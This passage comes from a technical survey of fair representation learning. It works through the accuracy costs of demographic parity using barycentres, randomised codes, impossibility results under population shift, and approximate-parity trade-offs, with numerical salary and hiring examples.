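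Suppose Z is normal with mean 0 in two equally large groups, with standard deviation 1 in group A and 2 in group B. An adversary that uses logistic regression on Z outputs a probability of 50% for everyone, because the group means are equal. But guessing B whenever Z is more than 1.36 away from zero is right 66% of the time, so a rule that selects the people with those values of Z has a selection rate 32 percentage points higher in group B than in group A.

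Experiments confirm that this failure occurs with trained encoders. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports that larger networks recover S after a smaller adversary has failed to, and *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) reports that even a new model with the same architecture as the adversary can recover it.

*Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) defines a certificate as an upper limit on the gap of every possible classifier. *FARE* (2022) explains that adversarial training gives no valid certificate in this sense, because it only approximately optimises an approximation of a quantity that nobody can compute exactly. If Z takes only a few values, an auditor can estimate δ directly as half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares of each value. *Fair Normalizing Flows* uses an invertible encoder, so δ can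 also be calculated for continuous codes, but only if the distribution of the original data is known. Kozdoba and colleagues consider this a significant assumption, since such distributions are generally hard to estimate.

### Randomised representations

When many people share the same inputs, a fair representation may need random draws to match the best fair predictor. Agarwal and Deshpande give an example with a yes-or-no outcome, which can be restated with 16 applicants, some of whom are qualified.

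| Group | CV | Applicants | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Without randomisation, a classifier must accept everyone or no one in group A, because they all have the same inputs. Parity then requires the same decision for group B. Either way, the classifier makes 8 errors, an error rate of 1/2. A randomised classifier can accept half of group A at random and the four members of group B with CV 1. In group A it accepts one unqualified applicant and rejects three qualified ones on average, and in group B it accepts two unqualified applicants. The error rate falls to 6/16, or 3/8.

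Agarwal and Deshpande turn this idea into a representation. They sort each group by the probability of a positive outcome and cut both groups at every rank where the probability changes in either. Everyone between two neighbouring cuts receives the same code, and people with identical inputs are split at random if a cut falls among them. Each code then contains the same share of each group, so the representation is fair.

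In the example, the only cut is at the halfway point of group B. The "top" code contains a random half of group A and everyone in group B with CV 1, and 62.5% of these people are qualified. The "bottom" code contains everyone else, of whom 37.5% are qualified. An ordinary classifier that accepts the top and rejects the bottom has an error rate of 3/8, the same as the best fair randomised classifier.

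The codes are always detailed enough for this. Among classifiers that accept the same top share r of each group, the error changes at a constant rate as r moves between two cuts, because the people added all have the same probabilities. So the error is smallest at a cut, and the codes can express every cut. Agarwal and Deshpande define the "cost of fair representation" as the error that a representation adds to that of the best fair classifier, and prove that it is zero for their construction.

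Parity can still reduce accuracy when this quantity is zero. Without parity, the best classifier accepts all of group A and rejects all of group B, making 4 errors, a rate of 1/4. Parity raises that rate by 1/8, and the representation doesn't raise it further.

Agarwal and Deshpande leave regression to future work, but their codes also work for squared error when the outcome is binary. Between adjacent cuts, every group's probability is constant, so the averaged quantile function is constant too. The codes are a coarser version of the randomised within-group rank, but they keep all the information needed for the prediction. In the example, the best fair predicted probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375.

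With randomisation, the same person may receive different decisions on different occasions, a drawback that Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge for classifiers. A regulator can avoid this by drawing each person's code once and storing it, although two people with identical inputs can still receive different codes. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) uses randomisation for a different purpose, to trade off accuracy, compression and a limited departure from parity.

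### The accuracy-invariance region

Zhao and colleagues describe every representation by two numbers. For regression, these are

Var E[Y | Z] and Var E[S | Z],

where S is coded as a number. The first is the variance of the outcome that Z explains, which equals Var(Y) minus the smallest mean squared error of any prediction from Z. The second is the variance of S that Z explains, so a smaller value means more invariance. The region contains the pairs that some representation achieves.

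A constant Z gives the pair (0, 0). Zhao and colleagues' main results assume that X determines both Y and S, so Z = X gives (Var(Y), Var(S)). The region is convex because an encoder can reach any point on the line segment between two points in the region by using one point's representation with some probability and the other's otherwise, and recording which one it used.

Let ρ be the correlation between Y and S. If Z keeps everything about Y, it explains at least a share ρ² of the variance of S. If it explains none of the variance of S, then

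Var E[Y | Z] ≤ Var(Y)(1 − ρ²).

Between these two ends, suppose that Z explains a share α of the variance of S, with α between 0 and ρ². The frontier can then be written as

Var E[Y | Z] ≤ Var(Y) · (|ρ|√α + √((1 − α)(1 − ρ²)))².

In the salary example without noise, ρ² is 21/110.2, or about 0.19. Z can explain at most 80.9% of the salary variance when α = 0, 88.1% when α = 0.01 and 95.0% when α = 0.05. The frontier is steepest near complete invariance.

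The zero-dependence end has a simple meaning for two groups. Code S as 1 in group A and 0 in group B. Its variance is p_A p_B, and its covariance with Y is p_A p_B (m_A − m_B), where m_s is the group's average outcome. The loss of explained variance is therefore at least

ρ² Var(Y) = p_A p_B (m_A − m_B)².

With two groups, Var E[S | Z] = 0 means the probability of belonging to group A is the same for every code, so Z is independent of S and the barycentre theorem applies. The exact loss is therefore p_A p_B W2², where W2 is the distance between the groups' outcome distributions, which in this noiseless setting are also the distributions of f*. The frontier includes only the gap between the means, so in the salary example it gives 21, the loss from equalising the means alone, instead of 21.84. The two values agree only if one group's outcome distribution is a shifted copy of the other's.

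The error can be much larger. In the earlier example of two groups of four people, the average outcomes are equal, so ρ = 0. According to the frontier, a fair representation then loses nothing. Because the groups are equally large, the actual loss is 0.25 × 144.5 = 36.1.

The frontier is loose here because its proof uses only variances and covariances. Zhao and colleagues write Y and S as linear functions of a feature vector φ(X), which may have infinitely many components. Each representation Z determines a matrix Var E[φ(X) | Z], which lies between zero and the full covariance matrix of φ(X). The proof optimises over all matrices in that range, including any that no representation produces. Zhao and colleagues call the data "regular" if every matrix in the range is produced by some representation, and show that the frontier is then exact. They prove that the data are regular when φ(X) is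 normally distributed and conjecture that regularity holds more widely.

If φ(X) is normal, then S is normal too, because it is a linear function of φ(X). That may be a reasonable approximation for age, but S can't be normal if it takes only two values. For a normal S, we can reach the zero-dependence end of the frontier by subtracting from Y the part that a linear regression on S predicts. The remainder is uncorrelated with S, which implies independence for jointly normal variables. The remainder explains a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of Y, which matches the frontier.

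With more than two groups, Var E[S | Z] = 0 doesn't guarantee fairness. If three equally large groups are coded as S = 0, 1 and 2, and Z records only whether someone is in group 1, the average of S is 1 for both values of Z. Z then explains none of the variance of S, although it identifies everyone in group 1. *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) makes the general point that an adversary with a squared-error loss may do as badly as possible while Z still depends on S.

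Zhao and colleagues also use the region to test whether trained representations are suboptimal. On a law school dataset, where the task is to predict undergraduate grades and S is gender, the frontier allows an explained variance of up to 0.040, but four methods reach only 0.013 to 0.022. Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four are far from the frontier. However, their frontier assumes that the features determine grades exactly, and 0.040 is nearly the full variance of the grades. If features such as test scores and family income leave much of that variance unexplained, a large part of the gap comes from noise that no representation could remove.

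### Computing the trade-off without training an encoder

A Pareto front is the curve of the smallest achievable error at each permitted level of unfairness. Training many encoders gives only an estimate of it, because each one may have stopped at a poor solution. Kozdoba and colleagues compute the front for classification directly, using two facts about the best representations:

- An encoder can treat people in the same group alike if their outcomes have the same probabilities, with no effect on the error or on the total variation distance.
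- Each code needs at most one such type of person from each group, because splitting a code that contains more types never increases the error and leaves the distance unchanged.

A representation then amounts to a pairing of types in group A with types in group B. For a yes-or-no outcome, a type is a probability of "yes". The method trains an ordinary classifier for each group, calibrates its probabilities, sorts them into bins, and finds the best pairing of the two sets of bins for each permitted total variation distance.

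Under exact parity, this becomes a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. Pairing a person from A whose probability is u with a person from B whose probability is v costs h(p_A u + p_B v), where h(q) is the smallest expected loss when the probability of "yes" is q. Kozdoba and colleagues note the similarity to optimal transport, and for squared error the correspondence is exact. In that case h(q) = q(1 − q), and

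h(p_A u + p_B v) = p_A h(u) + p_B h(v) + p_A p_B (u − v)².

The first two terms are noise, and their total is the same for every pairing, so the best pairing minimises the average of (u − v)². Matching by rank does this, and the last term then adds up to p_A p_B W2². The minimum cost over all fair representations is the same as the minimum over fair predictors given by the barycentre theorem.

Kozdoba and colleagues also extend the two-way argument to approximate parity for yes-or-no decisions. Any classifier is a representation with two codes, and its parity gap is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions over those codes. Conversely, the best classifier on any representation has a parity gap no larger than the total variation distance between the groups' distributions over that representation. The smallest error at each level of unfairness is therefore the same for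 classifiers as for representations.

The front separates the error that parity makes unavoidable from the error that a particular training method adds. On three benchmark datasets, the encoders from *Fair Normalizing Flows* had higher errors than the computed front and did not cover its whole range. But the computed front is an estimate. Except at exact parity, the solver may stop at a suboptimal solution, which makes the front too high. If the trained classifier that supplies the probabilities is overconfident, the front is lower than any method can reach. Computing the front also requires an outcome with only a few possible values, so this approach doesn't apply directly to salaries. For exact parity and squared error, an analyst can instead estimate f* in each group and calculate p_A p_B W2² from the two distributions, again without training an encoder.

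## Fair representations for unknown tasks and changing populations

A data holder who knows which single outcome others will predict can release the best fair prediction of it, and no fair representation allows a smaller error. Many data holders don't know the outcome in advance. For example, a credit bureau may supply records to banks that want to predict defaults, fraud or the demand for mortgages. A fair representation is attractive here because every prediction made from it alone satisfies parity, whatever the outcome. However, these predictions can be less accurate than those of a fair predictor built for one known outcome, and parity is guaranteed only while the population stays the same.

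### Why a data holder would release a fair representation

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) describe an arrangement with three parties in *Provably Fair Representations*. A data producer, such as a credit bureau, encodes the records. A data user, such as a bank, trains its own models on the encoded records, and a regulator oversees the process. The producer doesn't need the outcomes, which may be the bank's private records of earlier loans. The regulator can check one encoding instead of every bank's models.

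Xu and Strohmer give practical reasons for encoding the data before training instead of adjusting the outputs of a trained model. To adjust outputs, the user needs each person's group until the last step, which increases the risk of a leak, and has to repeat the adjustment for every new model, whereas the producer encodes the data only once. Xu and Strohmer also show that the root mean squared error of a model trained on encoded data is at most the error of the best prediction that the encoded data allow plus the distance between that prediction and the model's. The producer is responsible for the first term and the bank, which trains the model, for the second.

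The two papers disagree about whether the producer should also change the outcomes in the training data, as Xu and Strohmer do. McNamara and colleagues object that a bank interested in real defaults has little incentive to predict altered ones accurately.

A small total variation distance δ between the groups' codes limits the gap in selection rates but not their ratio. Suppose that 1% of group A and nobody in group B has a certain code, and that the groups' codes are otherwise almost identical. Then δ is about 0.01, but an employer who interviews only people with that code interviews nobody from B. McNamara and colleagues show that the worst ratio depends on the most revealing code. If η is the highest probability of belonging to A that any code implies, B's selection rate is at least

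p_A (1 − η) / (p_B η)

times A's. With equally large groups, every selection rule satisfies the four-fifths rule if no code implies a probability above 55.6% for either group.

They also bound the gap using the entropy of S given the code, which is the uncertainty about the group that remains once the code is known. With equally large groups, S has an entropy of 1 bit. An encoding that leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty can still allow a gap of 12 percentage points.

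### One representation for two tasks

Suppose the features are two test scores, X1 and X2, each standard normal in both groups. In group A, X2 = X1, and in group B, X2 = −X1. The groups are the same size. One employer wants to predict X1 and another wants to predict X2.

X1 has the same distribution in both groups, so a producer who releases only X1 gives the employer interested in X1 a perfect and fair prediction. The same is true of X2. But releasing both scores reveals everyone's group, because the scores have the same sign in A and opposite signs in B.

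The cost of serving both employers with one fair representation follows from a barycentre in two dimensions. For outcomes with several components, Le Gouic and Loubes (2020), in *The price for fairness in a regression framework*, prove that the cost of parity is the smallest value of

Σ p_s W2²(μ_s, ν) over all distributions ν,

where μ_s is the joint distribution of the regression function's components in group s. The squared distance between two points now adds up the squared differences in all components, so the cost is the total over the tasks.

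As with one outcome, giving the same predictions to a person in A with regression-function values u and a person in B with values v costs p_A p_B |u − v|². In the example, u = (a, a) and v = (b, −b), so

|u − v|² = (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2a² + 2b².

Both a and b have a mean square of 1, so the average is 4 for every matching and W2² is 4. The best fair representation raises the total error from 0 without parity to 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. Predicting 0 for both scores gives a total error of 2, so the best fair representation loses half of the information about the scores.

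Le Gouic and Loubes prove that a predictor can reach this minimum if each group's values have a density or if the predictor may randomise. In the example, each group's values lie on a line, so they have no density in the plane. A producer can still reach the minimum without randomising by releasing X1 and discarding X2. The error for X1 is then 0. Given X1, X2 is equally likely to be X1 or −X1, so the best prediction of X2 is 0 and its error is 1.

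The producer can also divide the loss equally between the tasks. One way is to release X1 for everyone whose X1 is between −1.54 and 1.54, which is about 88% of each group, and X2 for everyone else, with a label showing which score it is. The released data have the same distribution in both groups, and the error is 0.5 for each task.

If an employer might want to predict any combination w1·X1 + w2·X2 with w1² + w2² = 1, this release also has the smallest worst-case error of any fair representation. Its error is 0.5 for every such combination. The combination with equal weights is √2·X1 in group A and 0 in group B, so even a fair predictor designed for it has an error of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. A producer who knew that the employer wanted X1 could avoid any error, so for that employer the whole 0.5 arises because the producer did not know the task.

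A single fair representation for several tasks loses at least as much accuracy in total as a separate fair representation for each task. Each task alone could use the matching of people across groups that suits it best, but a joint representation has to use one matching for all of them. The two losses are equal if the people within each group rank in the same order on every outcome, because matching by rank is then best for all the tasks.

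Barycentres are harder to compute in several dimensions because there is no single way to rank the data. Xu and Strohmer simplify the problem by moving each group's data with an affine map (a linear transformation plus a shift). They prove that this gives the exact barycentre if each group's data are normal. For other data it gives the best affine approximation, and the groups' distributions may still differ.

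The two test scores also show why the form of the release matters. Releasing X1 as the feature and X2 as the outcome satisfies Xu and Strohmer's requirements, because X1 is independent of S, and so is the best prediction of X2 from X1 and S, which is X2 itself. But anyone with both columns can determine the group. If the producer doesn't know which columns people will treat as outcomes, Xu and Strohmer recommend the stricter condition that features and outcomes be jointly independent of S.

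Whether a fair representation is needed depends on who uses the data. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes malicious users, who want to discriminate, from users who want only accurate predictions. An employer who wants the most accurate prediction of X1 would use X1 even with both scores available, and the prediction would satisfy parity. The fair representation, with its accuracy loss of 1, protects against people who would combine the scores for another purpose.

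### The cost of mistrust

McNamara and colleagues measure what is lost when the producer doesn't trust the user with the original data. They consider yes-or-no decisions and combine accuracy and fairness in one number,

R(Ŷ) = R_Y(Ŷ) − λ R_S(Ŷ).

R_Y is the rate of wrong decisions about the outcome, with a weight for each type of error. R_S is the corresponding rate when we treat the decision as a guess of the person's group. The formula subtracts R_S because a decision that reveals little about the group is fairer, and λ sets how much fairness counts. The cost of mistrust is the smallest R that a user can achieve with the encoded data minus the smallest R with the original data. It is never negative, because someone with the original data could encode them and make the same decisions.

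For example, suppose λ is zero and both types of error have a weight of 1/2. Half of a bank's applicants have a credit record that implies a 90% chance of repayment, and the other half have a record that implies a 20% chance. With the original data, the bank lends only to applicants with the better record and misjudges 15% of all applicants. If the encoding merges the two records, the average chance is 55%, so the bank lends to everyone and misjudges 45%. The cost of mistrust is (0.45 − 0.15)/2 = 0.15. If the weaker record implied a 60% chance of repayment, the bank would lend to everyone with or without the merger, and the cost would be zero. The cost is zero exactly when the encoding never merges people for whom the best decisions differ.

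McNamara and colleagues bound the cost using the distance that the encoder moves each record. Let d(x, f(x)) be the distance between a record and its encoded version. If the probability of a positive outcome changes by at most l_Y per unit of distance, and the probability of belonging to a given group by at most l_S, then

cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ l_S) · E[d(X, f(X))].

If the bank's two records are one unit apart and the encoder moves both to the midpoint, l_Y is 0.7 and the average distance is 0.5, so the bound is 0.35, more than twice the actual loss of accuracy. The producer can measure the average distance without seeing outcomes, so the bound is useful when the task is unknown. However, it can be very loose. An encoder that doubles every feature moves the records a long way but loses no accuracy, because the user can reverse the change.

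A fair encoder cannot make the distance arbitrarily small either. In the two-score example, any fair encoding that returns a pair of scores must move the original pair by a mean squared distance of at least 1, because the scores are the outcomes in the barycentre problem.

Agarwal and Deshpande point out that this bound does not limit their "cost of fair representation", because the cost of mistrust uses a penalty for unfairness instead of requiring exact parity. Constructing their randomised representation requires the outcome probabilities, which the producer in McNamara and colleagues' arrangement may not have.

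### When the population changes

A fair representation stays fair for any new task in the same population, because parity does not depend on the outcome, but a change of population can make it unfair. Lechner and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no rule that doesn't give everyone the same answer is as unfair as possible in some population. They assume that each person's record determines their group, that both groups are non-empty, and that the new population can have any distribution over the possible records.

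The proof starts with a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Some person in A and some person in B must receive different answers. If the rule treats everyone in A alike, someone in B must receive the opposite answer, since the rule isn't constant. If the rule accepts some people in A and rejects others, anyone in B receives the opposite answer from someone in A. In a population where half the people have the first person's record and half have the second's, one group has a selection rate of 100% and the other has a rate of 0%.

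Any representation that gives at least two codes allows such a rule, so no useful representation can guarantee parity in every population. The result extends to numerical predictions, because a cut-off turns a prediction that varies into a yes-or-no rule that varies. Lechner and colleagues conclude that the designer needs access to the distribution on which the representation must be fair.

The population in this proof contains only two kinds of record, which is far more extreme than the change a university sees from one year's applicants to the next. The guarantee weakens gradually under smaller changes. Suppose that the groups' codes had a total variation distance of δ when the designer built the encoder, and that each group's distribution of codes has since moved by a distance t_A or t_B. By the triangle inequality, the gap in selection rates is now at most

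δ + t_A + t_B.

In the salary example, suppose that group B's regression-function values all rise by 4 while the employer keeps using the old formula, which was exactly fair before the change. B's predictions now average 51.7, while A's still average 47. A cut-off halfway between these averages gives B a pass rate 20 percentage points higher than A's. The employer can restore parity by calculating new ranks from the new applicants' features and groups, without waiting for their outcomes.

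A change in the relative sizes of the groups does not by itself violate parity. Lechner and colleagues present such a change as an obstacle to parity, using the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 loan applicants. But their formal definition compares the acceptance rates of the two groups, and these stay equal if each group's applicants resemble that group in the training set. A rule that accepts 30% of each group would accept about 24 of the 80 applicants and 11 of the 37.

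Group sizes do affect accuracy. If the shares in the salary example changed from 70:30 to 50:50, the old fair predictor would still satisfy parity, but its accuracy loss would be 30.2 instead of the minimum of 26. An analyst can reach the minimum by refitting the predictions to new outcomes using only the old representation, because it contains everyone's within-group rank.

Lechner and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for equalised odds, a different fairness condition. A classifier satisfies it if its decisions are independent of group among people with the same true outcome. This condition depends on the task, so a new task can break it even if the population stays the same.

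Suppose a representation allows perfect prediction of two outcomes, say whether people repay a loan and whether they buy a house, and every classifier based on it satisfies equalised odds for both tasks. The perfect predictor of house buying must then satisfy equalised odds for repayment. So, among people who repay, the share who buy a house is the same in both groups, and likewise among those who don't repay. Exchanging the tasks shows that, among people who buy a house, the share who repay is the same in both groups, and likewise among those who don't buy one. Together, these conditions make all four combinations of the outcomes equally common in both groups. No such representation therefore exists if either outcome's base rate differs between the groups. This result doesn't apply when the two outcomes are identical or exact opposites, such as default and repayment, because one perfect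 predictor then serves both tasks.

### What trained encoders achieve

Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks on the Adult census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, with sex as the protected attribute. They also trained an adversary to predict a person's sex from the last hidden layer, and a weight controlled how strongly the networks were trained to defeat it. The table shows the results and the lower bound from Zhao and Gordon's theorem on the sum of the two groups' error rates, given the measured parity gap.

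| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight on the adversary to 5 removes most of the gap and adds 0.009 to the error. Raising it from 5 to 50 adds another 0.035 but reduces the gap by only 0.004. Predicting a low income for everyone would give an error of about 0.25 and no gap, so the network with the largest weight loses half of the unconstrained network's advantage over that rule. Too large a weight can evidently reduce accuracy with little effect on the gap, so the final error of 0.201 is a poor estimate of how much accuracy parity requires giving up.

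Zhao and Gordon consider the results consistent with their theory, but the table does not test the lower bound because all five sums are well above it. Even the unconstrained network's sum exceeds 0.197, the minimum under exact parity.

The parity gap in the table is also only for the classifier that Zhao and Gordon trained. They did not train a new model to recover sex from the finished encoding, so the experiment shows that one predictor became nearly fair but not whether another user could build an unfair one from the same encoding.

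Zhao ran a similar experiment with numerical outcomes on the Law School data. The adversary estimated the W1 distance between the groups' codes, and the encoder learned to reduce it. The gap in the table is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of each group's predictions that fall below it. Each figure is an average over five runs, with error bars.

| Weight on the distance | Overall error | Gap between the groups' predictions |
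|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 ± 0.005 | 0.296 ± 0.044 |
| 0.1 | 0.034 ± 0.004 | 0.222 ± 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.030 ± 0.000 | 0.116 ± 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.034 ± 0.002 | 0.084 ± 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.035 ± 0.001 | 0.048 ± 0.059 |

The gap falls from 0.296 to 0.048, while the error rises by 0.001, which is less than the error bars. This does not show that parity barely reduces accuracy, because the error is lowest with a weight of 1, and if that improvement is real, the unconstrained network was not the most accurate predictor available. Zhao suggests that the method's limit on the network's parameters reduced overfitting. The error bar on the smallest gap is larger than the gap, so the method did not reliably reach near-parity.

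Zhao again measured the predictions and not the codes. A small W1 distance between the codes protects only against users whose predictors change slowly. If the distance is at most ε, and a predictor changes by at most ρ per unit of change in the code, Zhao proves that the gap is at most

2√(C ρ ε),

where C is the highest density that the predictions reach. With C = 1 and ε = 0.0025, a predictor with ρ = 1 has a gap of at most 0.1. For ρ = 100 the limit is 1, which is no protection at all.

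McNamara and colleagues tested the codes more directly. They trained an encoder to reproduce each record while an adversary tried to guess the group, without using the outcomes. They then trained a separate network to predict S from the codes, and used it to estimate the largest gap and the worst ratio of selection rates that any user could produce. They did this on the Adult data and on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, where the protected attribute was whether a person was African-American. In both datasets, the estimated gap and ratio improved as the weight on fairness increased, and the error in predicting the outcome rose only slightly. But the separate network was as small as the adversary, with one hidden layer of 100 units. A more powerful network might recover more about S, as *Fair Normalizing Flows* found when it tested other adversarial encoders.

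Estimates of this kind make encoders hard to compare. If one method guarantees its level of unfairness and another only estimates it, the second may look more accurate because it is less fair than reported. Kozdoba and colleagues therefore compared their computed Pareto front with *Fair Normalizing Flows*, whose encoders come with a guarantee if the distribution of the original data is known.

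## How much accuracy returns when parity is only approximate

Allowing a small gap between the groups' predictions recovers a large share of the accuracy lost to exact parity, because squared error grows with the square of the distance that predictions move. At the median rank in the salary example, the regression function predicts 50 in group A and 40 in group B. Exact parity predicts 47 for both, which adds 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21 to the mean squared error at that rank. Predictions of 47.3 and 46.3 leave a gap of 1 and add only 17.01, which removes 3.99, or 19%, of the added error. Widening the gap from 9 to 10 removes only 0.21.

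In general, shrinking a gap from D to d without changing the weighted average adds p_A p_B (D − d)² to the mean squared error. The first reductions in the gap therefore add very little error, and the last ones before exact parity add the most.

### Removing a fixed share of the unfairness

Chzhen and Schreuder define a family of predictors that runs from the regression function f* to the best fair predictor g*. They measure the unfairness U(g) of a predictor g by applying the formula for the accuracy lost under exact parity to the distributions of g's predictions in each group, which gives p_A p_B W2² for two groups. The unfairness of f* therefore equals the accuracy lost under exact parity, 21.84 in the salary example, and the two quantities have the same units. A predictor satisfies "α-relative improvement" if its unfairness is at most α times that of f*. Setting α = 0 requires exact parity,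 and α = 1 allows f* itself.

If the predictor receives S and f* has no ties, the most accurate predictor that meets the requirement is

g_α = √α · f* + (1 − √α) · g*,

and it raises the mean squared error by

(1 − √α)² · U(f*).

At α = 1/2, the weights are 0.707 on f* and 0.293 on g*. The applicant in group B, whose predicted salary is 48 under f* and 56.4 under the fair predictor g*, now gets a prediction of 50.5. The applicant in group A at the same rank gets 58.9 instead of 60. Removing half of the unfairness increases the error by 1.87, which is 8.6% of the 21.84 increase under exact parity.

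The proof applies the triangle inequality to distances between distributions. Let r = √U(f*), the root mean squared distance from the groups' distributions under f* to their barycentre. Any predictor that meets the requirement has group distributions at most √α · r from some common distribution. The distributions under f* are at least r from that common distribution, because no common distribution is closer to them than their barycentre. They are therefore at least (1 − √α) · r from the group distributions of any predictor that meets the requirement. Squaring this lower bound gives the smallest possible increase in error.

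The predictor g_α reaches this minimum by moving each group a fraction 1 − √α of the way to the barycentre. This leaves the weighted average at every rank unchanged, so the barycentre does not move and the remaining distance is exactly √α · r. Chzhen and Schreuder prove the geometric step for points in any space where barycentres exist.

They also show that these predictors are exactly the efficient ones, meaning that any other predictor has more error for the same unfairness or more unfairness for the same error. An analyst therefore needs only one number, U(f*), to draw the whole trade-off curve. Minimizing the excess error plus λ times the unfairness gives the same family, with α = 1/(1 + λ)². With λ = 1, for example, a quarter of the unfairness remains, and the excess error is a quarter of what it would be under exact parity.

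The table shows the curve for the salary example. The last column gives group B's pass rate divided by group A's if an employer selects everyone with a prediction above 50.

| α | W2 distance left | Share of full cost | Increase in error | Pass-rate ratio at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 0% | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.81 | 9.2 | 1% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | 8.6% | 1.87 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 25% | 5.46 | 0.52 |
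| 0.0625 | 2.5 | 56% | 12.29 | 0.74 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 81% | 17.69 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 21.84 | 1 |

Halving the unfairness loses little accuracy partly because α scales a squared distance, so α = 1/2 still leaves 71% of the W2 distance between the groups. Halving the distance itself corresponds to α = 1/4 and incurs 25% of the accuracy loss under exact parity. The choice of scale matters even more near exact parity, where allowing 1% of the original unfairness recovers 19% of the lost accuracy, while allowing 1% of the original distance recovers 2%.

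Reducing unfairness with little loss of accuracy can still leave decisions very unequal. At α = 1/2, group B passes the cut-off of 50 only 37% as often as group A. For this family to satisfy the four-fifths rule at that cut-off, at most about 19% of the W2 distance can remain, which raises the error by 14.5, or two thirds of the increase under exact parity.

### Setting a tolerance in the units of the prediction

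A regulator may prefer to state a tolerance in money. Wang and colleagues require the Wasserstein distance between the predictions of every pair of groups to be at most ε. If ε is 5 and the distance is W2, the employer in the salary example has to accept an increase in error of 0.21 × (10.2 − 5)² ≈ 5.7. An employer whose groups' predictions are only 4 apart has to change nothing. A relative rule such as α = 1/4 would make both employers halve their distances.

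For two groups and squared error, the best predictor again keeps the weighted average of the groups' predictions at each rank. Among the gaps between groups that meet the tolerance, it uses those closest in mean square to the original gaps. The best gaps depend on whether the tolerance limits W1, W2 or W∞ (the largest gap at any rank).

Suppose two groups have four people each, with regression-function values of 28, 42, 56 and 70 in one group and 30, 40, 50 and 60 in the other. The gaps are −2, 2, 6 and 10, so W1 is 5, W2 is 6 and W∞ is 10. The table shows the best gaps when the tolerance is half the relevant distance.

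| Requirement | Lowest rank | Second | Third | Highest rank | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| W1 at most 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1.63 |
| W2 at most 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.25 |
| W∞ at most 5 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.63 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

With W1, every unit of gap uses the same amount of the tolerance. Each further unit closed loses more accuracy than the last, so the most accurate plan shrinks every gap by the same amount, here 3, and closes smaller gaps completely. This rule is called soft-thresholding. With W2, large gaps use more of the tolerance per unit, and the best plan multiplies every gap by the same factor. With W∞, only the largest gaps matter, so the plan caps gaps at the tolerance and leaves smaller ones unchanged. Wang and colleagues prove that none of the three rules reverses the order of people within a group.

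The W2 rule gives the same predictors as Chzhen and Schreuder's family, since both shrink every gap by a common factor, √α. Halving the W2 distance therefore increases error by 2.25, compared with 9 under exact parity, the same 25% as in the salary example. Wang and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 people in two equally likely groups, averaged over 50 repetitions. Halving the W2 tolerance removed almost half of the gap on new data and increased error by about a quarter as much as exact parity did.

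Another simulation added 3 to the outcome of people in one group with a high value of one feature, which widened the gap between the groups mainly at the top. The W∞ rule left about 62% of ranks unchanged in a representative run. At half the original distance, the mean squared error was 1.42 with the W∞ rule, 1.72 with W1 and 1.75 with W2. The lower error does not make W∞ the better measure, because halving the largest gap is a different requirement from halving the average gap.

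A W∞ tolerance suits predictions that set an amount for each person, such as a salary, because it limits the gap between people at the same rank in different groups, at every rank. A W1 tolerance limits only the average gap, so it can leave a large one at the top, as the 7 in the table shows.

With more than two groups, limiting the distance between every pair gives different predictions from the α family, even when the distance is W2. Suppose three groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the population and have average predictions of 30, 40 and 50, with distributions that otherwise match. A tolerance of 10 requires the three averages to lie within 10 of each other. The most accurate choice is 37.1, 40 and 47.1, which leaves the middle group unchanged and raises the mean squared error by 14.3. With α = 1/4, the averages become 36.5, 41.5 and 46.5, and the error rises by 15.25. The top and bottom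 groups are 10 apart either way, but the α rule also moves the middle group towards the barycentre. Under the pairwise limit, the smallest group moves 2.5 times as far as the largest because its errors count for less in the average. In a three-group simulation by Wang and colleagues, the smallest group moved almost three times as far as the largest.

### Requiring only equal averages

For two groups, the mean squared gap over ranks is the squared average gap plus the variance of the gap across ranks. The cost of exact parity therefore splits into two parts:

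p_A p_B (average gap)² + p_A p_B (variance of the gap).

The first part is the error added by requiring only equal group means, which is 21.0 of the 21.84 added by full parity in the salary example. Dropping the rest of parity recovers very little accuracy there because group A's predictions are higher by a similar amount at most ranks. In the example with four people per group, the gap between groups averages 4 across ranks and its variance is 20, so equal means add only 4 of the 9 that full parity adds.

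Equalizing the group means can also widen the gap between the groups at some ranks. In the four-person example, the best predictor with equal means subtracts 4 from every gap, which leaves −6, −2, 2 and 6. The gap at the lowest rank triples in size, from 2 to 6, and the gap at the highest rank is still 6.

Wei and colleagues relax the equal-means condition by shrinking each group's deviation from the overall mean to a share α of its original size. They prefer this to capping the total deviation, which could hide a large deviation in one group. The best predictor is again a mixture, α · f* + (1 − α) times the best predictor with equal means, and its added error is (1 − α)² times the error added by requiring equal means. Their α scales the gap, while Chzhen and Schreuder's scales the squared gap, so the added error at α = 1/2 is 25% of its value at exact parity under Wei and colleagues' definition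 and 8.6% under Chzhen and Schreuder's.

### Limiting the difference in pass rates at every cut-off

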